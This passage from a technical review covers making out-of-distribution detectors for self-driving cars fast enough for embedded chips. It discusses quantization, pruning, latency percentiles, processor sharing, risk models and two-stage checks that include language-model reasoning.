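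All three winning designs used six flow fields, the most the search allowed. Yuhas and colleagues report a 51.2% cut in response time with a 0.7% loss of AUROC. These figures match the 8-bit design at 96 by 128 pixels. Shrinking the images further, to 48 by 64, reduced accuracy far more.

A smaller input does not always save time. On the Jetson, the 32-bit flow detector was 2% slower at 96 by 128 pixels than the original at 120 by 160, perhaps because its resizing method took longer.

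A genetic search is worth using only when there are too many designs to test one by one. The β-VAE search had 444 possible designs in each size range and needed at most 80 evaluations. The optical-flow search had only 40 designs in each range (two sizes, four interpolation methods and five numbers of flow fields), yet it ran for 100 generations of five designs. Testing all 40 would have been simpler and would have guaranteed finding the best one.

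### Lower precision

A network normally stores each weight as a 32-bit number. Quantization replaces it with a less precise one, often an 8-bit integer:

integer = real value / scale + zero point, rounded to a whole number

If a network's values run from −4 to 4, 8 bits provide 256 levels about 0.03 apart. The network then needs about a quarter of the memory it would need with 32-bit values, and many chips calculate faster with integers.

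The values that pass between layers need a scale too. Dynamic quantization calculates it for every image, while static quantization fixes it in advance using sample images. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the network can adapt to it. *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2024) compared the three methods on a β-VAE detector for a Jetson Nano. The uncompressed network took up 67.4 MB.

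| Method | Size | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 18.3 MB | 90.4 ms |
| Static | 17.8 MB | 56.1 ms |
| Quantization-aware training | 17.8 MB | 57.5 ms |

Quantization-aware training gave the highest AUROC of the three, above the uncompressed detector's 0.852. Overall, Bansal and colleagues report 38% less execution time for this detector, with an AUROC 1% below the original. They list no time for the uncompressed network, and 38% is also the difference between static and dynamic quantization in the table, so it is uncertain how much time quantization saves over the original detector.

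Lowering numerical precision affects some detectors' quality more than others'. In the tests by Yuhas and colleagues, 8-bit precision slightly improved the small β-VAE detector but lowered the small optical-flow detector's score from 0.942 to 0.904. Lower precision can also make a detector slower. On the Jetson's GPU, the 16-bit β-VAE detectors took longer than the 32-bit ones in most arrangements, probably because converting the numbers took extra time.

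Some chips cannot run every operation in a network. The β-VAE encoder used an activation function called leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers but keeps them negative. The Edge TPU supported only plain ReLU, which turns them into zero. The encoder outputs the logarithm of each latent variable's variance, which is negative when the variance is below 1, as it was for most variables. With plain ReLU, the encoder could not output these negative values, and the latent variables lost the partial separation that the detector relies on.

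Yuhas and colleagues solved this by having the network output the variance itself, which is never negative. The mutual information gap then rose above the original network's. Designers should therefore check which operations the chip supports before training, since replacing an unsupported one can change what the network can represent, even if the replacement looks minor.

### Pruning and distillation

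Shrinking the images may discard information that the detector needs. Bansal and colleagues therefore kept the image size fixed and shrank the network instead.

The β-VAE network was first pruned by setting the smallest weights across the whole network to zero. Its training loss hardly changed until about 60% of the weights had been removed, but AUROC fell sharply beyond about 50%, so a designer who watched only the loss would have pruned too far. The loss was also misleading for quantization, since the dynamic method had the lowest loss but quantization-aware training had the better AUROC.

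AUROC depends only on how the scores of changed images rank against those of ordinary images, so if compression raises both equally, the loss gets worse but AUROC stays the same. However, after extreme pruning had set about 90% of its weights to zero, the optical-flow detector gave low scores to nearly all images, so its loss improved while its AUROC collapsed.

Setting scattered weights to zero mainly saves storage, because ordinary software still multiplies by the zeros. To cut running time, Bansal and colleagues removed whole layers. Their method prunes half the weights, removes the layer with the largest share of zeros, and trains the smaller network to imitate the original. It repeats these steps until AUROC falls below the designer's limit, then returns to the last acceptable network and searches for the largest share of weights it can prune.

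The choice of which layer to remove matters more than how many weights that layer holds. Removing one fully connected layer from the β-VAE network cut it from 17 million weights to 7 million. Removing a convolutional layer, which picks out local patterns in the image, left only 400,000 weights but gave a lower AUROC.

For the optical-flow detector, the full method cut execution time by 20% on the GPU and 28% on the CPU, with AUROC within 5% of the original. According to the formula for the shortest possible delay, if AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the detector needs about 65% more images before it raises an alarm. Even if it used the 28% time saving on the CPU to process more images, its alarm would come about 19% later. If the detector already keeps up with the camera, the faster network would not shorten the delay.

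Before compression, the β-VAE detector had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a false alarm rate of 25%. At 20 images a second, that is 18,000 wrongly flagged images an hour. Compression did little further harm, since AUROC stayed close to its original value, but the detector would still need much stricter alarm rules to be usable in a car.

### Dividing the work between processes and chips

A detector can run as one program or as a chain of programs that pass images along. If it has three stages of 20 milliseconds each, a single program that finishes one image before starting the next handles about 17 images a second. In a chain, the first stage can start on a new image while the later stages process earlier ones, so the chain could handle 50 images a second. Each image would still take 60 milliseconds, plus the time to pass data between programs.

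Yuhas and colleagues compared such a chain with two single-program versions in ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. The chained β-VAE detector responded more slowly on every processor and at every precision, and handled no more images per second. They suspect the computers ran short of memory and kept moving data to and from much slower storage. A chain might do better on a vehicle's computer with more memory, but a designer should start with a single program and split it only if measurements show a gain.

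Moving work to another chip also takes time. Feng and colleagues measured three detectors on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, first on its CPU and then, as 8-bit versions, with an Edge TPU connected by USB. They used only one flow field for the flow detector because the version with six took about half a second on the Pi.

| Detector | CPU only | With Edge TPU | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 230.5 ms | 20.6 ms | 14.3 → 3.7 MB |
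| Optical flow, one field | 149.4 ms | 58.3 ms | 8.7 → 2.4 MB |
| Reconstruction | 346.5 ms | 492.0 ms | 101.0 → 25.5 MB |

The reconstruction detector became four times smaller but 42% slower. Most of its decoder could not run on the Edge TPU, so intermediate results had to travel back over the USB cable, and the transfer took more time than the chip saved. The encoder-only detector sends back only a few latent variables and became 11 times faster.

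The optical-flow detector gained less because calculating the flow took 31.7 milliseconds on the CPU in both versions. This step takes up more than half of the remaining 58.3 milliseconds, and a faster network would not shorten it, so the total could not fall below 31.7 milliseconds that way. An automotive chip with a hardware accelerator for optical flow could shorten this step, and NVIDIA lists one among the features of its DRIVE Orin chip.

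### Why the slowest times matter

Every alarm must arrive before the vehicle has to start braking, so engineers judge response time by percentiles instead of the average. The 99th percentile is the time within which the detector finishes 99% of images. At 20 images a second, 720 images an hour take longer than that, and 72 take longer than the 99.9th percentile.

*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) reports timings for a different kind of safety monitor, measured during a two-hour drive on public roads. The monitor checks sensor readings against 60 rules, such as a minimum distance from obstacles, and ran on a Raspberry Pi 4 in the vehicle's boot. New readings arrived 85 times a second, so the monitor had 11.76 milliseconds to finish each cycle. The mean time was 9.57 milliseconds, the 99th percentile 10.71 and the maximum 11.09, so it met the deadline in all 612,000 cycles.

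The mean makes the margin look larger than it was. If the designer had added 12 more rules and all times had grown in proportion, the mean would have been 11.5 milliseconds, still within the deadline. But the 95th percentile would have risen from 10.62 milliseconds in the real test to 12.7, so the monitor would have missed more than four deadlines every second.

This monitor was unusually steady because it performs the same operations whatever the readings are. Other programs vary more. *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes an autoencoder that looks for faults in train doors. *RAMS* (2026) includes times for a small perception network on a heavily loaded computer, and *VLA-HWBench* (2026) covers models that control robots from images and written instructions.

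| Program | Computer | Typical time | Slow cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule monitor | Raspberry Pi 4 | 9.57 ms (mean) | 10.71 ms (99th percentile) |
| Door-fault autoencoder | Jetson AGX Xavier | 4.98 ms (mean) | 8.92 ms (maximum) |
| Small perception network | Jetson Orin | 4.1 ms (mean) | 6.12 ms (99th percentile) |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a robot model | Jetson AGX Thor | 250 ms (median) | 360 ms (95th percentile) |

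Estimating a high percentile takes many measurements. The 99th percentile for the perception network comes from 200 images, so it depends on the slowest two or three. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 image in 1,000 is late, a tester needs about 3,000 images with none late, or two and a half minutes of video. Showing that fewer than one image an hour is late takes about three hours with none late. Slow images tend to come in clusters, so both figures are minimums. A longer test may also find a slower image, so the longest time in a test can't be treated as the worst case.

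The car industry's main benchmark for AI computers also measures delay in slow cases. Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025), in *MLPerf Automotive*, chose the 99.9th percentile for its driving tasks because it captures irregular delays and still lets a company finish a test run in about a day. In their trial on a shared server, a network that finds objects in real road images took 73 to 76 milliseconds on average and 102 to 105 at the 99.9th percentile. It would meet a 100-millisecond deadline if judged by its mean, but not if judged by the 99.9th percentile.

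Buyers can use MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* to compare computers. None of its tasks is OOD detection, but a designer can copy the method. One of the benchmark's two test modes sends images at a fixed rate, as a camera does. The other sends each image as soon as the computer finishes the previous one, so it cannot show whether a backlog would build up.

The test should also record temperature, since a hot chip may slow itself down. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition on a Jetson Orin Nano, timed each component on every frame and logged the chip's temperature and GPU use once a second. Designers can use such logs to check whether slow frames coincide with high temperatures or heavy GPU use.

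### Times on current hardware

The detector studies used small, old computers. As late as December 2025, Rahiminasab and colleagues tested their distilled encoder on a Jetson Nano. Feng and colleagues report that the Edge TPU can perform up to 4 trillion operations a second, while Shojaei and colleagues give a range of 5 to 1,000 trillion for automotive chips.

A small encoder that takes 50 milliseconds on a Jetson Nano might take only a few on a current automotive chip. Copying images and starting each calculation would then take up a larger share of the total time, so a 37.5% saving on an old board may be much smaller on a new one.

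Recent measurements of other networks show that running times on one computer are a poor guide to running times on another. In *VLA-HWBench*, the robot model X-VLA was faster than SmolVLA on a Jetson AGX Thor (77 against 191 milliseconds) but slower on an AMD computer (206 against 140 milliseconds).

A published running time is useful only if the software and settings are reported along with the board. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports that the robot model π0.5 took 310 milliseconds on a Jetson Orin and 127 on a Jetson Thor. *VLA-HWBench* reports a median of 405 milliseconds for the same model on a Jetson AGX Thor, about three times the other paper's Thor figure, presumably because the software and settings differed.

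How much the detector's running time matters also depends on how long the rest of the driving system takes. In *Trailblazer-F* (2026), a driving model on a Jetson AGX Orin in a vehicle took 1.7 seconds on average to produce a plan, and a faster method cut this to 0.87 seconds. In *PRISA* (2026), a roadside safety system on a Jetson AGX Thor took 21 milliseconds to find and track objects in lidar data and 143 milliseconds to predict their paths. When other steps take this long, saving 5 milliseconds in the detector hardly changes how soon the vehicle reacts, though it frees the processor for other work.

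The number of cameras is a stronger reason to compress. NVIDIA's *High-Performance In-Vehicle Computing for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a current platform with two DRIVE AGX Thor chips and 14 cameras. If each camera delivers 20 images a second, a detector that watches all of them has to score 280 images a second. It has less than 3.6 milliseconds for each image if it processes them one at a time.

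### What to repeat after compression

Compressing a detector changes the scores it gives to the same images, so it needs a new set of calibration scores. Yuhas and colleagues had to recalculate the calibration set for the 8-bit β-VAE detector.

Compressing a detector can invalidate its calibration without changing its AUROC. Suppose the scores of ordinary images are normally distributed and the designer set the threshold so that 5% of them exceed it. If compression raises every score by one standard deviation, AUROC stays the same, but 26% of ordinary images exceed the threshold. The designer therefore has to choose the threshold, offset and time window again, using recorded drives scored by the compressed detector. If the detector skips images on the vehicle's computer, it should also skip them when scoring the recorded drives.

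Compressing the perception network can have the same effect on a detector that uses its class scores or internal features. A Mahalanobis detector, for example, then needs new class averages and a new covariance matrix. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 quantization methods on ten networks that match images with text. Quantization often made the networks' confidence less accurate. Readjusting a single scaling factor afterwards reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 1.1 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the original networks.

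The next step is to measure sensitivity again for each kind of change, at the permitted false alarm rate, because tests on ordinary images can miss losses on other images. In *Recti-Q* (2026), 4-bit quantization left several networks' accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged but lowered it substantially on damaged images and unfamiliar styles of picture. Bouguerra and colleagues studied 8-bit networks that had lost less than 2% of their accuracy on ordinary images. On average, these networks' resistance to noise, blur and simulated weather improved by 8.9%, while their accuracy on natural changes such as sketches fell slightly. The two studies used different networks, methods and precision, so a designer cannot predict from them whether quantization will help or harm in fog.

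Both compression methods for detectors also need out-of-distribution images during design. The genetic search used them to score every candidate, and Bansal and colleagues used them to decide when to stop removing layers. Both methods keep what helps detect the kinds of change in those images, but may discard what is needed to detect others. For example, switching to greyscale did not worsen detection of rain or brightness changes, but it could hide a dust storm that tints the scene orange or a camera fault that affects one colour. Similarly, a removed layer might have been useful only for detecting a dirty lens.

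Testing the compressed detector on a kind of change left out of the search can reveal some of these losses. A designer can also run the original and compressed detectors on the same large collection of recorded drives and look at the images on which they disagree most. This needs no labels and can turn up conditions that nobody thought to include in the search, but it won't reveal changes that both detectors miss.

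## Sharing the processor with the perception network

Even a compressed detector needs processor time, and on a small computer it takes that time from the perception network. The detectors that Cai and Koutsoukos built took about as long to run as the driving networks they monitored, so adding one can nearly double the load. A detector can make a vehicle less safe if it causes the perception network's result to arrive too late to be useful, finishes too late itself, or makes the car brake unnecessarily.

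### How one program makes another late

Suppose a perception network takes between 210 and 250 milliseconds per image, with all times in that range equally likely, and its deadline is 250 milliseconds. When it runs alone, it always meets the deadline. If a detector uses the same processor for 10 milliseconds before each run, the network misses the deadline whenever it takes more than 240 milliseconds, which happens for one image in four.

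Running the network first keeps the detector from delaying it, but the detector is then late on the same quarter of the images. This often does less harm, because rain lasts for many images and the detector's next result will usually show it. Liu, Yao and colleagues use the term "priority inversion" for less important computations that run ahead of more important ones. Running the detector first but only on every fourth image makes the network late on about 6% of images, but increases the detection delay.

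The Duckiebot was also short of computing power. To fit lane following and OOD detection onto one Raspberry Pi, Yuhas and colleagues limited lane following to five updates a second and used only the lower half of each image. The robot ran ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee that a program will get processor time by a deadline. Yuhas and colleagues say this may have caused the late results that led to the five collisions. *Demo Abstract* (2022) describes a later robot that ran an OOD detector, an object-detection network and lane following together on an embedded computer, and stopped for unfamiliar objects.

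### A risk model for both components

Yuhas and Easwaran put lateness and wrong answers on one scale. Their example is an emergency-braking system in which an object-detection network decides whether to brake. An OOD detector watches the same images, and the car brakes if either component calls for it. The risk is the sum, over all possible failures, of each failure's probability multiplied by its severity:

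R = Σ P(Eᵢ) × S(Eᵢ)

The system can fail in two ways. It can miss a hazard, meaning that an obstacle is present and the car does not brake, or it can brake when there is no obstacle. A fault tree traces each failure back to the events that must combine to cause it. A result that misses its deadline is discarded and triggers nothing, which gives:

- Missed hazard = the detector raises no alarm in time, and the network either overlooks the obstacle or is late while an obstacle is present.
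- Needless braking = there is no obstacle, and either the detector raises an alarm or the network reports an obstacle.

Adding the detector makes the car less likely to miss a hazard, because both the detector and the perception network would have to miss it. It also makes false alarms more likely, because an alarm from either one is enough. The designer looks for the input sizes, detector type and thresholds that give the lowest risk without keeping the processor busy for a larger share of the time than the network did alone.

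In this model, a correct OOD alarm counts as a failure if the road ahead is empty. This is reasonable because a driver following behind has to react to the braking whether or not the rain was outside the training range. A more sensitive detector can therefore raise the risk.

The following example uses invented numbers. Obstacles appear in 60% of images, and heavy rain in 10%. The network overlooks half of the obstacles in heavy rain and 2% otherwise. The detector flags 90% of the rainy images and 2% of the others, and always finishes in time. On a shared processor, the detector makes the network late on 5% of images. A missed hazard has a severity of 3, and needless braking has a severity of 1.

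| | Missed hazards | Needless braking | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 4.1% of images | 0% | 0.12 |
| Detector on its own processor | 1.4% | 4.3% | 0.08 |
| Detector on the shared processor | 4.0% | 4.3% | 0.16 |

The detector reduces the risk by about a third when it has its own processor, and raises it by about a third when it shares one. Sharing cancels nearly all the protection because it makes the perception network late on ordinary dry images, where the detector rarely raises an alarm. Correct alarms on empty, rainy roads account for 3.6 percentage points of the 4.3% needless braking.

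### The braking system on a Jetson Nano

Yuhas and Easwaran tested their method on images from a simulated town in CARLA. They used software to add rain at ten levels, from 0 to 90%, with 5,000 images at each level. The object-detection network, YOLOv7-tiny, performed worse above 10% rain, so they trained both components on the two lowest levels and treated the other eight as out-of-distribution.

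The detector and the perception network shared the GPU of a Jetson Nano with 2 GB of memory, which could run only one of them at a time. The detector always ran first, because the network used the GPU for nearly the whole interval between images and the detector might otherwise never have run. Yuhas and Easwaran used 1,000 images to estimate the share of results that were late.

Every candidate design requires training two networks, and a grid search with the study's step sizes would cover 784 combinations of input size and detector type. Bayesian optimisation found the best design within 30 iterations in 75% of trials.

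| | Network alone, 4 images/s | With detector, 4 images/s | With detector, 3 images/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.6337 | 0.2104 | 0.2735 |
| Network input (pixels) | 192 × 192 | 160 × 160 | 384 × 384 |
| Network threshold | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Detector input (pixels) | none | 64 × 64 | 16 × 16 |
| Processor busy | 92.5% | 92.3% | 66.5% |

At four images a second, the best design gave the network images with 31% fewer pixels to leave enough processor capacity for the detector. Choosing the best network first and then adding a detector would have kept the 192-pixel input and probably exceeded the processor limit. In all experiments, the β-VAE detector had a lower risk than the reconstruction detector, which often missed its deadline.

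The abstract reports a 42.3% reduction in risk, which matches the difference between the two risks, 0.6337 − 0.2104 = 0.4233. But risk on this scale is not a percentage, and a drop from 0.6337 to 0.2104 is a 67% reduction.

No design met the requirements at five images a second. The lowest risk was slightly higher at three images a second than at four, even though each image had 333 milliseconds instead of 250. The design for four images a second would also run at three, with fewer late results, so the difference may come from chance in training and in the search. Yuhas and Easwaran consider the two risks about equal and conclude that, once deadlines are met, the quality of the two networks limits how low the risk can go.

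The processor worked for about 221 milliseconds per image at three images a second and 231 milliseconds at four, even though the network's input had nearly six times as many pixels at the slower rate. One possible reason is the network's threshold. A threshold of 0.61 leaves far fewer candidate boxes to sort through than one of 0.14, and Yuhas and Easwaran note that the network's running time depends on the number of boxes. If the threshold is the reason, a designer has to measure the time again after changing it.

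### What the risk figures depend on

The model counts any vehicle or pedestrian in the picture as a hazard, even a distant one, so braking is the right answer much more often than on a real road. A car that braked on every image would never miss a hazard, and its risk would equal the share of images with no vehicle or pedestrian in view. Yuhas and Easwaran do not report that share, but their results put an upper limit on it. Heavy rain fell in 80% of the images. If the detector flagged all of those, and rain was as common on empty roads as on busy ones, at most 26% of the images were empty (0.2104 / 0.8). Braking on every image would then have had a risk of at most 0.26, far below the 0.6337 of the network alone and not much above that of the best design. If more of the images were empty, the detector must have missed some of the heavy rain.

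Heavy rain is much rarer on most real roads, which can reverse the result of the worked example. Adding the detector on the shared processor lowers the risk from 0.73 to 0.39 when 80% of images contain rain, but raises it from 0.12 to 0.16 when 10% do. The detector delays the network in all weather but helps mainly in rain, so it lowers the risk only when more than about 17% of images contain rain. Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge that the calculated risk is valid only if the test data contain the same mix of conditions as the road. In *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vasiliuk (2025) objects to averages altogether because they can hide a rare event with severe consequences, and instead proposes estimating the largest risk to expect within a limited number of inputs.

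Severity is another uncertain input. Yuhas and Easwaran chose 3 for a missed hazard, which can end in a head-on collision, and 1 for needless braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. The two risks they reported are so far apart that their combined design would still be safer than the network alone if both failures counted equally. The choice between combined designs depends more on the severity values. A risk of 0.21 could come from missed hazards on 2% of images and needless braking on 15%. A design with rates of 5% and 7% has a slightly higher risk, 0.22. If a missed hazard counted only twice as much as needless braking, the second design would have the lower risk, 0.17 compared with 0.19.

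Whether to use a detector at all can also depend on the ratio. In the worked example, a detector with its own processor lowers the risk if a missed hazard is at least 1.6 times as severe as needless braking, but a detector on the shared processor does so only if a missed hazard is at least 38 times as severe. Using a gentler fallback than hard braking can raise the ratio.

The model also treats each image as independent of the one before. At 50 km/h, with 6 seconds before the car must brake, the system has 24 images in which to notice an obstacle. If the network overlooked it on 20% of images independently, it would almost never miss it in all 24. But rain that hides an obstacle in one image probably hides it in the next, so the real chance of missing it in all 24 is between zero and 20%. Needless braking is more worrying when counted per image. It accounted for more than half of the remaining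 risk, so the best design braked needlessly on 11 to 21% of images, or once every 1.2 to 2.4 seconds on average. In practice these images would come in succession, and the car would stand still for as long as it rained.

The model also makes the less obvious assumption that, when the detector and the network both finish in time, the detector is no more likely to raise an alarm on images the network gets wrong than on others. The formulas therefore include correct and false alarms only as a sum, so a device that raised alarms at random, equally often and equally fast, would get the same risk. In reality, heavy rain both triggers alarms and causes errors, which is the reason for having a detector. In the worked example with separate processors, this assumption would put missed hazards at 3.6% of images instead of 1.4%.

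Two of the printed formulas also differ from the fault tree. The formula for the network alone counts every late result as a missed hazard, even on an empty road, while the one with a detector counts late results only when an obstacle is present, which favours the detector. The formula for missed hazards with a detector also cannot be right as printed, because if the detector were equally likely to stay silent whether or not the network was late, the formula would leave out the obstacles that the network overlooked. The reported risks are reliable only if they were not calculated with these formulas. A designer can avoid these problems by running both components on the same recorded drives, on the vehicle's computer, and counting the two failures directly.

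### A cheap check first, a costly one when needed

Another way to limit the load is to divide the detector into two stages. A cheap check that takes time c₁ examines every image, and a costly one that takes c₂ examines only those that the cheap one flags. If q is the share passed on, then

mean time = c₁ + q × c₂

worst-case time = c₁ + c₂

Two stages save time on average only if the first stage's time, c₁, is less than the average time it saves on the second, (1 − q) × c₂. Baruah, Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally ordering IDK classifiers subject to deadlines*, give an example with classifiers that can output "I don't know". A fast classifier takes 5 units of time and classifies 60% of inputs, and a slow one takes 10 and classifies all of them. Together they take 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9 units on average, slightly less than the slow one alone, but 15 in the worst case. A first stage that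 takes 3 units and classifies only 20% of inputs would raise the average to 11, so it would be better to leave it out.

A designer with a fixed deadline must check the worst-case time. Baruah and colleagues give methods for finding the order with the shortest average time among those that always meet the deadline.

For a detector, q depends on the weather. If p is the share of out-of-distribution images, and s₁ and f₁ are the first stage's sensitivity and false alarm rate, then

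q = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × f₁

The table uses a first stage that takes 5 milliseconds, with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, and a second stage that takes 60 milliseconds.

| Conditions | Out-of-distribution images | Passed on | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drive | 0.1% | 5% | 8 ms |
| Frequent showers | 20% | 22% | 18 ms |
| Long storm | 100% | 90% | 59 ms |

If the camera delivers an image every 50 milliseconds and the perception network needs 35, the detector can use the remaining 15. On an ordinary drive, the detector's average running time fits easily within that limit. In a storm, the detector takes longer than the interval between images, so it would delay the perception network when conditions already make perception difficult. Waymo's remote operators faced the same kind of surge in demand during the power cut in San Francisco.

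The designer can limit how often the second stage runs, for example to once every ten images, or run it on a different processor. In *Optimal Synthesis of Robust IDK Classifier Cascades*, Baruah, Burns and Davis (2023) construct sequences of classifiers that are fast when predictions of this kind hold and slow down only within set bounds when they are wrong.

The second stage checks only the images that the first stage flags, so it can't correct the first stage's misses. If it confirms a share s₂ of the true alarms it receives, the overall sensitivity is s₁ × s₂. When s₁ is 90% and s₂ is 95%, that is about 86%. To reach 99% overall, s₁ and s₂ must both exceed 99%. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, which raises q. If reaching that sensitivity pushed the first stage's false alarm rate from 5% to 20%, the mean time on an ordinary drive would rise from 8 to 17 milliseconds.

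In return, the second stage can remove false alarms. If each stage wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images and their errors are independent, both stages flag only 0.25%. At 20 images a second, that cuts false alarms from 3,600 an hour to 180. If both stages wrongly flag the same images, all 3,600 remain. Baruah and colleagues expect classifiers that use different sensors to be nearly independent, and those that use the same image at two resolutions to be strongly dependent. A second stage that uses radar may therefore remove more false alarms than a larger network on the same camera. *Scheduling Classifiers for Real-Time Hazard Perception Considering Functional Uncertainty*, by Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues, addresses the related problem of scheduling imperfect classifiers that must find hazards within a fixed time.

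### Fast checks followed by slow reasoning

The gap between the two stages is largest when the second is a large language model. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for drones and also tests its detectors on simulated driving scenes. In the first stage, an object-detection network lists what the camera sees, and a small language model turns the list into an embedding, a row of numbers that represents its meaning. The system compares this embedding with stored ones from ordinary operation and raises an alarm if even the closest are too different. In the second stage, a large language model judges whether the scene is dangerous and chooses a fallback.

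On a Jetson AGX Orin, detecting the objects took 25 milliseconds. Embedding took 28 milliseconds with a small model, MPNet, and 320 with a larger one, Mistral. Step-by-step reasoning took an average of 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4, both queried over a network. These models are old, so their times are a poor guide to those of current models, but any second stage that writes out its reasoning will take much longer than one that only computes an embedding.

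The driving scenes in CARLA contained traps for perception networks, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard.

| First stage | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet embedding | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral embedding | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP image embedding | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP, on routes missing from the stored set | 99% | 57% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 40% | 13% |

MPNet misses 31% of the anomalies, so they never reach the second stage. Mistral misses only 5% but takes 11 times as long. When the time to find the objects is included, MPNet can examine six scenes in the time Mistral needs for one. If MPNet's errors were independent from one image to the next, six attempts would catch 99.9% of anomalies. But a billboard looks much the same in six successive images, so the real figure is probably much closer to the 69% MPNet catches in one. The results for both models also assume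 a perfect list of objects, which no real vehicle has.

CLIP works directly on the image and needs no list, but its false alarm rate rose to 57% when the stored images came only from routes without anomalies. It reacted to the unfamiliar look of the other streets. A manufacturer would have to store images from nearly every street where its cars drive, or accept frequent calls to the second stage.

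The second stage also makes mistakes. In written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. If the 89% rate held on the road, a system with Mistral as its first stage would respond to 85% of dangerous anomalies.

The vehicle has to stay safe while the second stage is working. Sinha and colleagues use a planner that computes a path to each possible fallback and keeps these paths identical for the longest time the language model may take, so the vehicle can still reach whichever fallback the model chooses. The drone slows down while it waits. In 500 simulated scenarios, it reached the chosen landing area every time with this planner, 23% of the time with a planner that ignored the wait, and 15% of the time with one that began planning only after the danger was confirmed.

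The guarantee holds only if the language model's answer arrives within the allowed time, which was 1.5 seconds in the simulation. GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average, about twice that. A car at 100 km/h covers 86 m in 3.1 seconds, but if it can see only 100 m ahead, it must start braking within 36 m. It would therefore have to brake at the first stage's alarm, and the language model could only decide whether to continue or cancel the stop.

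False alarms from the first stage would therefore be a problem in a car. At ten checks a second and a 5% false alarm rate, a new false alarm would come on average two seconds after the last one was settled. If each took 3.1 seconds to settle, the car would spend about 60% of an ordinary drive waiting for an answer. That share would be lower if false alarms came in clusters, but the first stage would still need a much stricter threshold, and so would catch fewer anomalies.

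*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that avoids the wait by doing the slow reasoning in advance. During normal operation, an image model searches for safe places to stop, and a language model lists what could go wrong nearby, such as injuring a worker. The system stores these results, so when a separate monitor raises an alarm, it only has to compare the scene with the stored dangers and plan a path. The times were measured on a drone with a Jetson Nano.

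| Step | When | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Find places to stop | in advance | 5.8 s |
| List possible dangers | in advance | 3.7 to 15.7 s |
| Prepare the comparison | in advance | 3.9 to 5.4 s |
| Check a scene for danger | after the alarm | 0.011 s |
| Plan a path | after the alarm | 1.28 s |

The fast check was no less accurate than slow reasoning. On written descriptions of driving scenes, its best version recognised 83% of the dangerous scenes and 98% of the safe ones, compared with 88% and 85% for the best of three language models asked about each scene directly. But in a test with a walking robot, the embedding model used in that version recognised only 51% of the dangerous scenes and 82% of the safe ones, and a different embedding model did best. Embedding models therefore need to be compared separately for each vehicle.

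Planning now takes most of the time after an alarm, averaging 1.28 seconds. That is nearly all of the 1.3 seconds available at 100 km/h on a dry road, and about a fifth of the 6 seconds available at 50 km/h. The stored results also go out of date. In the 5.8 seconds it takes to find a place to stop, a car at 100 km/h covers 162 m, so a free stretch of hard shoulder seen 100 m ahead would already be behind it. The method suits slow vehicles, or situations where a map can supply stopping places well in advance.

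### Early exits

A single network can also work in stages. An early-exit network has extra outputs after some of its intermediate layers, so it can stop there if an image looks easy. The later layers reuse the earlier layers' results, so the worst case is about one full pass, compared with c₁ + c₂ for two separate networks.

*MOOD* (Lin, Dutta Roy and Li, 2021) adds five exits to an image classifier. The detector compresses each image with a standard format such as PNG and uses the compressed size to choose an exit. Simple images compress well and leave early, while detailed ones continue to the end. At each exit, the detector calculates the energy score and subtracts that exit's average for ordinary images, so one threshold works for all five.

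They tested it on ten sets of unusual images and report that it used 22% less computation on average than a full pass, and 71% less on the simplest set. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the detection AUROC was 0.913, slightly above the 0.905 for the energy score at the last exit, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 94%.

Much of this saving may disappear on the road. The test images were 32 pixels wide and ranged from handwritten digits to photographs, whereas a car's camera mostly sees detailed scenes that would run through the whole network. Compressing an image took negligible time at that size but would take longer for a full camera image. Lin and colleagues also counted arithmetic operations, not time. Foggy images may be simple enough to stop at the earliest exits, which may not detect them reliably. Those exits worked well for digits, which look nothing like the training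 photographs, but fog changes a street scene much less.

Other work suggests that stopping early often reduces accuracy. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) compares layers in several kinds of image network and finds that most detect unusual images best near the last layer. Early layers generally do worse, though the exceptions depend strongly on the network.

*When Less Compute Is More* (2026) reports on three pretrained outlier detectors with 10 or 12 layers. Their average performance stayed fairly stable when they stopped a little early and fell considerably when they stopped earlier still. Stopping at the best layer for each dataset improved performance by 4.7 to 7.3% over the last layer, but that layer varied widely between datasets, and finding it required knowing which inputs were outliers. A designer can't know in advance which layer will suit the next unfamiliar scene, and so should use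 recorded drives to choose the exit layers and check how sensitive the detector is to each kind of change at every exit.

Early exits free processor time for other software, but they help the perception network meet its deadline only on images that exit early. If heavy traffic or falling snow makes every image detailed, each one takes the full time. The designer must therefore either reserve enough time for a full pass on every image or set a fixed exit for busy periods and accept the sensitivity measured at that exit.
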